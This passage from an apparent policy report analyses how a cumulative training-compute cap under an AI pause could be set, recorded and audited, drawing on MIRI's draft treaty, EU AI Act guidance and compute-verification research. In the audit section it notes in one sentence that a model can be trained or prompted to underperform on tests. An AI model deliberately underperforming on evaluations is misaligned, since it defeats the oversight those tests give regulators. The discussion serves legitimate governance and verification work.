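MIRI's proposal is ten times stricter. People could keep using models made before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and could post-train them with up to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues explain that governments cannot stop people from using many of these models because developers have openly released the weights, but they believe governments can still prevent large modifications.

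The limits on hardware make this plausible. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times the allowance. At that rate, someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could make one modification that uses the full allowance of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

MIRI's draft allows a model already over the limit 10^23 FLOP for each new run. Under a cumulative cap, that amount would have to cover all the model's training after the pause began.

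Erben and colleagues provide figures that show what an allowance of this size would permit:

| Training | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning of Tülu 405B | 5 × 10^20 | 0.005 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 |
| All post-training of DeepSeek-R1 | 8 × 10^23 | 8 |

Preference tuning, Tülu's training on pairs of answers, is a reasonable guide to the cost of a small correction. AllenAI could have repeated it 200 times within the allowance. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, would have exceeded it in Llama's case, but that estimate is shaky. Erben and colleagues assumed 1,000 tokens per example and 9,000 training steps, and guessed from Llama's pre-training that each step used 16,000 examples:

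6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 1,000 × 9,000 × 16,000 = 3.5 × 10^23

If Meta actually used fewer than about 4,600 examples per step, the fine-tuning would have fitted within 10^23.

The allowance would rule out another R1, as MIRI presumably intends, and would restrict the largest models even more. R1's 20% may not be typical, since Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about how it divided its compute. But if the developer of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model also used 20% for post-training, that would be 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times the allowance. The developer could make corrections to its existing model but could not repeat anything like its original post-training.

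Even a small compute allowance may permit a large gain in ability. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. R1's allowance would be 2.5%. The model had only 1.3 billion parameters and the gain was on a single test, so a large model might improve much less. Still, inspectors would have reason to test legacy models after lawful modifications as well as unlawful ones.

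A fixed allowance also needs some care around the limit itself. A legacy model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP has only 5 × 10^22 left under the ordinary cap, while one with 1.05 × 10^24 would receive an allowance of 10^23. The model that was already over the limit could thus have twice as much further training. A drafter can remove this anomaly by giving each legacy model whichever is larger, its remaining room under the cap or the allowance. If S is the starting balance:

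Further training = max(10^24 − S, 10^23)

MIRI's draft has the opposite anomaly, because it treats all further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. A small pre-agreement model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP could not be trained further in a run larger than 10^23 FLOP, although its developer could train a new model from scratch with 10^24 FLOP. The formula would allow the small model another 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

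### A share of the original compute

A fixed compute allowance allows less additional training for a larger model. Using C = 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is parameters and D is training tokens, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on about 450 billion more tokens, but Llama 3.1 405B on only 41 billion more. Setting the allowance as a share of each model's original training compute would treat models of different sizes more evenly.

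The European Commission uses a share for this reason in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, though for another purpose. The Act places duties on the provider of a model. Under the Commission's indicative threshold, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly.

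The rule does not apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. The provider must track the model's cumulative compute for the Act's reporting threshold, but no amount of further training makes it a new model.

The AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies the extra time to each model's whole lifecycle. If a pause exempted "existing models" in the same sense, the original developer could add 10^26 FLOP to an old model and claim it was still the same model. A pause should instead define an existing model by its exact weights on a particular date.

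An allowance of one third is also far too large for a cap of 10^24. R1 could receive more new training than the law permits for a new model, and a model of 5 × 10^26 could receive about 170 times as much as the law permits. Lowering the share helps only partly. A share of 2.5% would give R1 10^23, the same as MIRI's rule, but would still give the larger model 1.25 × 10^25. A share of 0.02% would give the larger model 10^23 but R1 only 8 × 10^20.

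Setting the allowance as a share of past compute also rewards developers for training as much as possible before the pause begins. With a one-third share, every three FLOP used beforehand would allow one more afterwards. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it made the proposal, and Epoch AI's central projection is that the compute used in the largest runs will grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs, and therefore the largest allowances, would grow about 21-fold in two years. Under a fixed allowance, developers would still have a reason to hurry, but hurrying would not increase their allowance.

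### Repeated modifications

If a law allows each modification to use a third of the compute behind a model, the total after several modifications depends on what the third refers to. Suppose it refers to the running total, including earlier modifications. Starting from C, the total after n modifications is:

C × (4/3)^n

Since (4/3)^8 is 9.99, eight modifications multiply the compute almost exactly tenfold. R1 would go from 4 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the third always refers to the original compute, the total grows more slowly:

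C × (1 + n/3)

A tenfold increase then takes 27 modifications. That is better, but a developer with enough chips could still complete them in a few months.

The Commission measures modifications against "the original model", which suggests the slower formula, but it does not explain which model counts as the original when several companies modify a model in turn. If each company uses at most a third of the original model's compute, none becomes a provider, so the original is presumably still the first company's model. Twenty-seven companies could then increase its compute tenfold without any of them taking on a provider's duties. A company that goes above a third becomes the provider of the modified model. The next company would presumably measure its modification against that larger model, so the permitted additions would compound.

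The guidelines have no rule for adding successive modifications together. This matters less for paperwork requirements than it would for a prohibition, because the Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. A cap can avoid the problem by fixing the base on the first day of the pause and adding up every later modification. The total could then never exceed four thirds of the starting balance under a one-third share, or the starting balance plus 10^23 under MIRI's fixed amount.

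### Exemptions for safety work

Drafters may want to exempt safety work from the allowance. The exceptions MIRI's draft allows include safety evaluations, even those that need runs above 10^24 FLOP.

Exempting evaluations is fairly easy to justify. Most only run the model, and the Commission leaves such diagnostic work out of its compute totals. Some involve training, for instance when researchers fine-tune a copy of a model to see what a thief could make it do. That training can be exempt if the researchers delete the copy afterwards, but the compute should count if anyone keeps the copy or builds on it.

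Safety training is harder to exempt because its effects remain in the model. Erben and colleagues advise counting it toward cumulative compute because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities, and the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable. Tülu's preference tuning, for example, raised its average score across a set of benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.2. Training a model to write more secure code also teaches it something about how insecure code fails. If safety training were exempt, developers would have an incentive to label their reinforcement learning as safety training.

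Erben and colleagues considered a reporting threshold, where counting safety training may at worst subject a model to additional duties. The case for an exemption is stronger under a prohibition, because counting safety training could prevent a developer from repairing a dangerous fault. But a fixed allowance already meets much of that need. A correction the size of Tülu's preference tuning would use half a percent of an allowance of 10^23 FLOP, and nobody would have to decide whether its purpose was safety.

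The hard case is a developer who has used up the allowance on other improvements and then discovers a serious fault. The law could reserve part of the allowance for repairs, say 10^22 FLOP, enough for 20 corrections of 5 × 10^20 FLOP each. The developer would need approval to use the reserve, and inspectors would test the model before and after the repair. They could reject the new version if it had become noticeably more capable in areas unrelated to the fault. Inspectors would then be comparing two models instead of judging the developer's motives, although their tests could miss improvements. Compute used for repairs should still count toward the model's total, so that a later developer inherits an accurate figure.

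### Legacy models with unpublished compute

Many developers have never published how much compute they used, so officials applying a cumulative cap may have to estimate past use. Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute from its parameters and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of training, when those details are available. When they are not, it often compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. In tests on models with known totals, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was about 10^24.

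Estimates for other models are even less certain. Epoch AI describes its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. It gives no figure for OpenAI's o3. It does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because these models may not follow the usual relationship between training compute and performance.

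Uncertainty about a model's training compute matters more under a one-third share than under a fixed allowance. Under a fixed allowance, officials need to know only that Claude Opus 4 is over the limit, and every estimate puts it there. Under a one-third share, its allowance could be anything from 1.7 × 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range fifty times as wide as the limit for a new model. A share also gives developers a reason to overstate their compute, whereas an ordinary cap gives them a reason to understate it.

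A company that modifies a model but does not know and cannot estimate its original compute uses the Commission's fallback threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A drafter who insisted on a cap set as a share of original compute could apply a similarly low default to the original developer, who would have to produce evidence to get a larger allowance.

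With a fixed allowance, the starting balance matters only for models that might be under the limit. The 90% range for Epoch AI's benchmark method extends to errors of a factor of five, so estimates between about 2 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP leave doubt about whether a model is over the limit. The safest default is to presume that a legacy model without adequate records is over the limit and give it 10^23 FLOP. If its true total was 4 × 10^23 FLOP, its users would lose 5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training that the formula would have allowed. They could recover it by finding the original records, which will be difficult if they downloaded the model from a company that no longer exists.

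## Calculating and recording a model's compute

Suppose a developer has a checkpoint of an 80-billion-parameter model with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP of recorded training compute. The developer wants to train the model on another 1.3 trillion tokens, which should take 25 days on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cumulative cap of 10^24 FLOP allows another 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Of the two common ways to estimate the new run's compute, only one gives a figure within that limit.

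According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pre-training run. A law that caps training compute therefore has to specify how to measure it.

### The steps before and after a run

The developer first identifies the exact checkpoint it is starting from, because each checkpoint has its own balance. It then estimates the compute of the planned run, adds the inherited balance, and compares the sum with the cap. If the sum is within the cap, it trains the model and logs the compute as it goes. At the end, it adds the measured compute to the inherited balance to get the new checkpoint's balance.

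The estimate improves as the run approaches. Erben and colleagues write that three to twelve months ahead, a developer has only an approximate parameter count and a rough idea of how many chips it can get. In the last two weeks, it has a final configuration and has committed the chips. They recommend that developers notify the regulator at this point under the EU's AI Act. Under a cap, a refusal this late would leave the developer paying for idle chips, so it would probably want a provisional answer earlier. They also suggest that developers report a minimum and a maximum planned duration. A regulator enforcing a cap should use the maximum to calculate the compute it compares with the limit.

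Correcting the entry after the run is good enough for a reporting rule. But under a prohibition, a developer that finds its model has reached 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the end of the run has already made an unlawful model. It should therefore keep a running total and set the run to stop automatically at the limit. This takes little extra work, since training programs already count the tokens they process.

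Developers also adjust their methods during a run. Under the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would approve a set of small modifications in advance, and developers would report each one as they made it. The running total should reflect any change that affects the compute per token, such as a switch to longer texts.

### Estimating from chips or from parameters

The hardware method starts with the chips:

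C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the common 16-bit number format, and 25 days is 2.16 million seconds. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. If the developer assumes 40%:

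C = 1,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (2.16 × 10^6) × 0.4 = 8.5 × 10^23

The parameter method uses the formula C = 6ND:

C = 6 × (8 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^12) = 6.2 × 10^23

A mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters that used only 80 billion for each token would give the same result, because N counts only the active parameters. A developer can also freeze some parameters and train only the rest. Each frozen parameter still takes four operations per token, compared with six for a trained one, so freezing 99% of a model's parameters saves only about a third of the compute.

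The account could close at any of three totals, including one that averages the estimates by taking the square root of their product, the geometric mean:

| Entry (FLOP) | Hardware | Parameters | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| New run | 8.5 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 7.3 × 10^23 |
| Closing balance | 1.10 × 10^24 | 0.87 × 10^24 | 0.98 × 10^24 |
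| Under a limit of 10^24 | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |

Experts disagree about which method is better. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, accepts both but describes the parameter method as more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation, because it is simple, works for any kind of training, and reveals less about a model's design. They concede that only the parameter method can show how much compute went into a particular technique. The hardware method is also harder to apply when two processes share a chip, which can happen in reinforcement learning if the same chips generate attempts and train on them.

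A cumulative cap that excludes some kinds of computation therefore needs the parameter method, with the hardware figure as a check.

### Why the two estimates disagree

The difference in the example may not be a measurement error. Erben and colleagues define utilisation as the tokens the chips process per second as a share of the most they could process for that model. Processing 1.3 trillion tokens in 25 days implies a utilisation of only 29%. Putting 29% into the hardware formula gives 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as the parameter method, because both figures now come from the token count.

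The 40% must therefore have come from somewhere else. It might be a guess made before the run, or a count of every operation the chips performed. A count of every operation would include recomputation. To adjust its parameters, a model needs the intermediate results of its own calculations. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. If the computer repeats the whole first pass through the network, each parameter takes eight operations per token instead of six:

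8 × (8 × 10^10) × (1.3 × 10^12) = 8.3 × 10^23

Recomputation could therefore explain nearly all of the difference. In that case, the chips would have performed about 8.5 × 10^23 operations, but about 2.1 × 10^23 of them would have been repeated calculations done only to save memory. Averaging the two estimates would give 7.3 × 10^23, which is neither the number of operations performed nor the number that contributed to the model.

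The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude recomputation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that it should be counted, because such exclusions allow developers to leave out substantial parts of their work. That is a fair concern about exclusions in general, but recomputation is a poor example, because a developer with more memory could train an identical model without it. Counting it would make the model's legality depend on the developer's equipment. It is better to exclude recomputation and require the developer to document how much it used.

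The parameter formula can also underestimate compute because it leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, which takes more compute as texts get longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed one, a difference of about 6%. They consider the simple formula adequate in most cases. A developer close to a cap should use the detailed one.

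### Averaging the estimates

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The researchers propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the average. They specify the geometric mean in the main text but the harmonic mean in the annex. The harmonic mean is never higher than the geometric mean, and in the example it would give 0.97 × 10^24 instead of 0.98 × 10^24.

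They write that averaging reduces the typical difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18, the square root of 1.4. But 1.18 is only the factor between the average and each estimate. If the lower estimate is correct, the average is 18% too high, and if the higher one is correct, it is 15% too low. Averaging makes a figure more accurate when errors are equally likely in either direction, but recomputation always pushes the hardware estimate up.

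Averaging also gives a developer an incentive to understate one estimate. Suppose a run used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer reports a correct hardware-based estimate but a parameter-based estimate of only 5 × 10^23. The geometric mean is 8.7 × 10^23 and the harmonic mean is 7.5 × 10^23, so the run appears lawful under either average. The two estimates differ only threefold, whereas Erben and colleagues' example of an implausible difference is more than tenfold.

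Under a cap, the developer should have to explain the difference and then use the higher of the corrected estimates. In the example, subtracting 2.1 × 10^23 for documented recomputation would reduce the hardware estimate to about 6.5 × 10^23 and the closing balance to 9.0 × 10^23, which is lawful. If the developer could not explain the difference, it would have to stop the 25-day run after just under 22 days, which seems a tolerable penalty for poor records.

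### Tolerances under a prohibition

The European Commission lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

Erben and colleagues use a figure of 20%, but for something different. Developers could leave minor techniques out of their detailed records if these techniques together used less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. They chose 20% by rounding up the 18% discrepancy that remained after averaging. If a developer also left these techniques out of its total, the effect would resemble a tolerance:

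| Allowance | Most compute behind a report of 9.9 × 10^23 | Highest report that guarantees compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, Frontier Model Forum | 1.04 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| 20% left out, Erben and colleagues | 1.24 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| 30%, European Commission | 1.29 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^23 |

Erben and colleagues defend this looseness by noting that thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten, so mistaking 2 × 10^25 FLOP for 4 × 10^25 makes little practical difference. That may be acceptable for a reporting rule. Under a prohibition, however, a developer that chose the most favourable assumption at each step in good faith could train to almost 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP and stay within the Commission's margin.

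A drafter could lower the limit to 7.7 × 10^23 to compensate, but this would penalise developers who measure carefully. A better rule would require the upper end of the developer's uncertainty range to stay below 10^24. A developer whose records give an uncertainty of 5% could then plan for about 9.5 × 10^23, while one with an uncertainty of 30% would have to stop at 7.7 × 10^23.

The tolerance can also be stricter once a training run ends. The European Commission allows 30% partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training is finished. By the end, the developer knows the exact number of tokens and has its hardware logs, so it doesn't need as wide a margin.

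Each entry should carry forward the uncertainty in the running total as well as the total itself. If a model has gone through ten equal runs, each with an independent error of 30%, the errors will partly cancel and the total will typically be wrong by about 9%. But if every developer chose the lowest defensible estimate, the errors would not cancel, and the total would be as inaccurate in percentage terms as each run. An official who sees only the final total cannot tell whether the errors cancelled.

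### Number formats

Computers can store the numbers in a neural network at different levels of precision. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 uses 16, and FP8 uses eight. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform each second. Erben and colleagues write that a model trained in FP32 is only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. They therefore count every operation equally, whatever its precision, as do the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum.

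Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or the equivalent number in FP16, whichever is higher. They do not define the equivalence for operations, but they rate chips by multiplying speed by the number of bits. If the same conversion applies, an FP32 operation is worth two in FP16 and an FP8 operation is worth half of one. For a run of 6 × 10^23 operations:

| Format | Equal counting (FLOP) | Higher of actual and FP16-equivalent (FLOP) |
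|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| FP16 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| FP8 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |

The two rules differ only for formats more precise than FP16, which large developers have little reason to use for most of their training. Both prevent a developer from halving its counted compute by switching to FP8. Equal counting is simpler, and the small benefit of FP32 hardly justifies counting each FP32 operation as two.

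The number format also matters for the hardware method, which must use the chip's peak speed for that format. If the 1,000 H100s in the example worked in FP8 at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in 25 days. A developer that used the FP16 speed by mistake would record half that. When chips use several formats at once and the developer cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

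Compute is harder to count for experimental networks with one-bit weights, because they replace multiplications with simpler additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the coefficient in 6ND could fall to 0.16 for large models of this kind. The run in the example would then count as 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 6.2 × 10^23. However, they obtained 0.16 from the energy these networks save, and a low-energy addition is still an operation. A cap should count the additions, or developers could do almost forty times as much training under the same limit.

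### What an entry must contain

A later developer or official should be able to repeat the calculation from the account alone. Erben and colleagues list the technical documents that this requires, including details of the chips and the model's design. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that describes each activity and its purpose, shows the calculation, and justifies any estimate or exemption. A cumulative cap also needs a reliable way to connect each run to the ones before it. An entry should therefore contain at least the following:

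| Item | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Their fingerprint, and the parent entries |
| Final weights | A fingerprint of every version the developer keeps or releases |
| Data | A fingerprint, the number of tokens, the lengths of the texts, and any text generated by models |
| Code and design | The exact version of the code, total and active parameters, number formats, and recomputation |
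| Hardware logs | The type and number of chips, hours of use, and utilisation |
| Calculation | Both estimates, the assumptions, and the range of uncertainty |
| Exclusions | Any compute left out, with the reason |

A fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, so a developer can use the fingerprint to confirm that it has the checkpoint described in an entry. Developers often convert weights to a lower-precision number format before releasing them, which also changes the fingerprint. The entry should list the fingerprints of these converted versions too, so that their users can find it.

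Parent entries should refer to checkpoints, not model names. Casper and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, yet DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Both can be true because each name covers several checkpoints, but an account organised by name would list each model as the other's parent.

The hardware logs can be summaries. According to Erben and colleagues, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so separate logs for every chip would be unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips in use, average utilisation and total running time.

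The Frontier Model Forum suggests that when several variants of a model exceed a reporting threshold, developers should report only the best one in each period, for instance every six months. A compute account must also include the other variants, since someone may later build on them. Each variant the developer keeps needs at least a short entry with its own fingerprint and the compute added to make it.

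### Where the records fail

A model's cumulative compute depends on how much compute was used to produce the weights it started from, which a developer may not know if it downloaded them. Casper and colleagues would exempt compute used to produce existing open resources, because records of that compute are often inconsistent and anyone can already use the resources without effort. They suggest still counting this compute if the developer itself released the resource recently, for example in the previous six months, so that it cannot publish a half-finished model to avoid counting the compute already used.

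This exemption would defeat the purpose of a cumulative cap. If the checkpoint in the example had come from another company's open release, its recorded compute would start at zero and the run would be lawful by either method. Casper and colleagues were not writing for any particular law, and they do not settle how to treat open models that have already passed a threshold.

For models made after a pause began, the law could instead forbid further training of any weights that have no account. Companies that wanted others to build on their models would then have a reason to publish the account with the weights.

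Developers face a similar problem when they train on the outputs of a model available only through an API, an online service that answers requests without revealing the model's weights or, often, its size. Casper and colleagues would let them estimate the compute behind those outputs from the market price of compute. At MIRI's figure of around $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a developer that paid $100,000 for outputs could record 10^23 FLOP. This estimate would usually be too high, because the price of the outputs includes the seller's profit, but it could be too low if the seller charged less than its costs.

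The Frontier Model Forum, like the Commission, leaves abandoned experiments out of the total, but each still needs an entry so that its compute can be added if the developer later uses its weights. Suppose the developer in the example had abandoned a branch after 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP of training and later averaged its weights into the final model. The closing balance, calculated with the geometric mean, would rise from 0.98 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^24 FLOP.

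Some developers may also move to continuous training, in which a model receives updates indefinitely and no run clearly ends. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should notify the regulator when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. In the account, the developer can close an entry every month, because the dates on which entries begin and end don't affect the total. A model with a balance of 8 × 10^23 FLOP that receives 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training a week will reach the limit in ten weeks.

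### The burden on developers

There is little evidence about what calculating and recording compute would cost. Erben and colleagues expect that major developers already track their compute carefully because it is so expensive. They acknowledge that companies' internal estimates may be less formal and traceable than a regulator would require, and that calculating everything twice adds work. Casper and colleagues mention regulatory burden and the security risk of sharing sensitive information. Neither group estimates the cost in money or staff time.

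Storing the weights and text should be cheap compared with a run that costs something like a million dollars. In the example, the weights take up 160 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the text takes up about five terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. The staff time needed to document data and justify exclusions would probably cost more than storage, and leaked records could reveal a company's training methods to its competitors.

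Small developers could keep much simpler records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of companies that rent out computing power, notes that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single job. A company that fine-tunes a model on eight H100s for a day can perform at most 7 × 10^20 operations in FP16. It could record that figure without measuring utilisation, and the overestimate would use up less than a thousandth of the cap. Only developers close to the limit would gain much from a more precise calculation.

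## Auditing a compute account

Suppose the developer of the 80-billion-parameter model submits an account with an inherited balance of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP and a new run of 6.2 × 10^23. The total of 8.7 × 10^23 is within the limit of 10^24. The true total would be higher if the new run used more compute than declared, if it started from a more heavily trained checkpoint, or if the developer left out another run altogether. An auditor needs different evidence to rule out each of these, and how much evidence depends on the kind of cap:

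| Question | Per-run cap | Cumulative cap |
|---|---|---|
| Is the declared amount right? | Matters for the current run | Matters for every run in the lineage |
| Did the run start from the declared weights? | Makes no difference | Determines the inherited balance |
| Did the developer leave out any runs? | Matters if a missing run exceeds the limit | Matters for any run in the model's life |

An unreported run of 10^22 FLOP is too small to break a per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP, but it can put a model over a cumulative cap of the same size. If the model's reported runs total 9.95 × 10^23 FLOP, the unreported run brings the true total to 1.005 × 10^24 FLOP.

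### Checking the declared amount

An auditor can begin by comparing the developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of training compute. Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is little evidence of misreporting. Close agreement is also weak evidence that the account is accurate, because the developer supplies the numbers behind both estimates. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting.

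Electricity use provides a partly independent check. Erben and colleagues suggest using the energy consumed in training to work out how long the chips ran. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them running for 25 days would use about 420 megawatt-hours, plus the energy for cooling and other equipment. If the run had really been twice as long, the developer would have to explain another 420 megawatt-hours. But an auditor would struggle to spot a discrepancy of 10%, and couldn't tell from an electricity meter which model the chips were training.

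Auditors can also use records from companies that rent out chips. For billing and maintenance, these companies already track how many chips a customer had and for how long, which sets an upper bound on the size of a run. In the example, the chips could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^24 operations in 25 days, or 1.3 × 10^24 at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range. The declared 6.2 × 10^23 is less than half of either figure, so the records would be consistent with both a lawful run and an unlawful one.

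Cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. A regulator may also have no power to demand them. Erben and colleagues report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and suggest that the European Union could start by encouraging developers to request the records as proof of compliance.

In the remaining check, an auditor can estimate the finished model's training compute from its benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does for models with unpublished totals, and investigate if the estimate is much higher than the declared figure. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an estimate of 1.9 × 10^24 for the example model would be within its ordinary error. A high score could also come from better data or a new training method rather than undeclared compute. A low score is weak evidence of honesty, because developers can train or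 prompt a model to underperform on tests.

A model's performance reflects all of its training, so a surprisingly good score might reveal that a developer understated the compute inherited from earlier runs. An auditor can infer very little from the score about the size of the latest run. Performance testing is therefore one of the few checks that suit a cumulative cap better than a per-run cap.

### Re-running parts of a training run

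An auditor could verify a run by repeating all of it, but that would cost as much as the original. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed repeating only small parts. The developer would keep a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints from throughout the run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed the idea into a procedure:

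1. Before training, the developer calculates a seed from fingerprints of all its data. A public random number generator uses the seed to set the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data would change both.
2. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment of the run.
3. Afterwards, the auditor recalculates the seed and confirms that it produces the recorded starting weights and data order.
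4. The auditor selects some segments. For each, it loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, trains it on the recorded data, and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end.
5. The auditor applies cheaper tests to every segment, and re-runs any that look suspicious.

If the transcript passes, the auditor can calculate the run's compute from the number of parameters and tokens in it.

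A re-run never reproduces the weights exactly, because chips introduce tiny differences in their arithmetic. The auditor therefore calculates a relative error:

error = (distance between the re-run weights and the saved weights) / (average distance the two moved from the starting checkpoint)

An error close to zero means that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. The auditor has to choose a tolerance loose enough for honest developers to pass but strict enough to catch false records.

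The cheaper tests rely on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a piece of training text, Choi and colleagues measure:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

A model's memorization of a training text is usually highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that text, and then fades. In a test that joined checkpoints from two different runs into one false record, memorization of the earlier segments ended abruptly at the join. The weights also moved unusually far there.

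The memorisation test cannot detect data that the developer never declared, because the auditor has no copy to test. Choi and colleagues added 50% more web text to one segment and, in another experiment, 5% computer code. In both cases the weights moved further than expected, and re-running the segment revealed the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could go undetected.

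This weakness matters less for a compute cap than for a ban on particular data. Suppose a developer declares a run of 100 segments but hides additional training equal to a fifth of the declared compute. If it adds 50% to each segment it alters, it has to alter 40 of them. An auditor who re-ran five segments at random would have a 93% chance of choosing at least one of the 40. A developer who altered only one segment would probably escape detection, but would have hidden training equal to only 0.5% of the declared compute.

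Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute with a 1% sample of the data, not counting any re-running of segments. At MIRI's figure of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the tests would cost about $13,000 for a run at the limit, and re-running five of every 100 segments would add $50,000. That seems affordable for the developer or the regulator.

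The evidence comes from much smaller models. In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens, which takes about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 150,000 times less than the illustrative limit. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters and found that the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models. The effect weakened near the end of training, when the learning rate falls. They describe their tests as an opening proposal and do not claim that the tests are provably secure.

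A more serious gap is that the procedure does not cover reinforcement learning. The developer must commit to the data before training, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during training. The procedure can handle ordinary datasets that arrive one after another, because it can calculate a new seed for each. Choi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open problem. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, so a cumulative cap could depend on entries that auditors have no established way to verify.

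Developers may also refuse to hand over their data and weights. Shavit suggests using a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The developer would first give the auditor only fingerprints of the files, then load the files themselves onto the cluster, where the tests would run without anyone copying the files out. The cluster's chips would need to be similar enough to the originals to reproduce the training.

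### Checking the starting weights

A genuine transcript can still mislead if it begins too late. Shavit notes that a developer might report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" from the previous run's final weights. He proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that an auditor can reproduce from a short seed.

Under a cumulative cap, a run could start either from seeded random weights or from a checkpoint whose fingerprint already appears in an account. Requiring every run to start from seeded random weights would forbid anyone to continue training a checkpoint. When a run starts from a checkpoint, the auditor compares the fingerprint in the account with the first checkpoint in the new transcript, then follows the parent entries back until every branch reaches a run that started from seeded random weights.

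If auditors have already approved the earlier entries, they need to test only the new run, so the work need not grow with the length of the lineage. The developer has to keep the new run's full transcript until that test is done. A checkpoint of the example model, including the optimizer state, would occupy about a terabyte, so a run with 100 checkpoints would need about 100 terabytes of storage. After the audit, the developer could delete most of the checkpoints.

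Under a per-run cap, the auditor doesn't need to check how much compute went into a run's first checkpoint, unless the cap counts a continued run together with the earlier ones. The auditor still needs a transcript to verify the amount of compute the run used, but it doesn't matter whether the first checkpoint contains random numbers or the result of 10^25 FLOP of training.

### Testing whether two models are related

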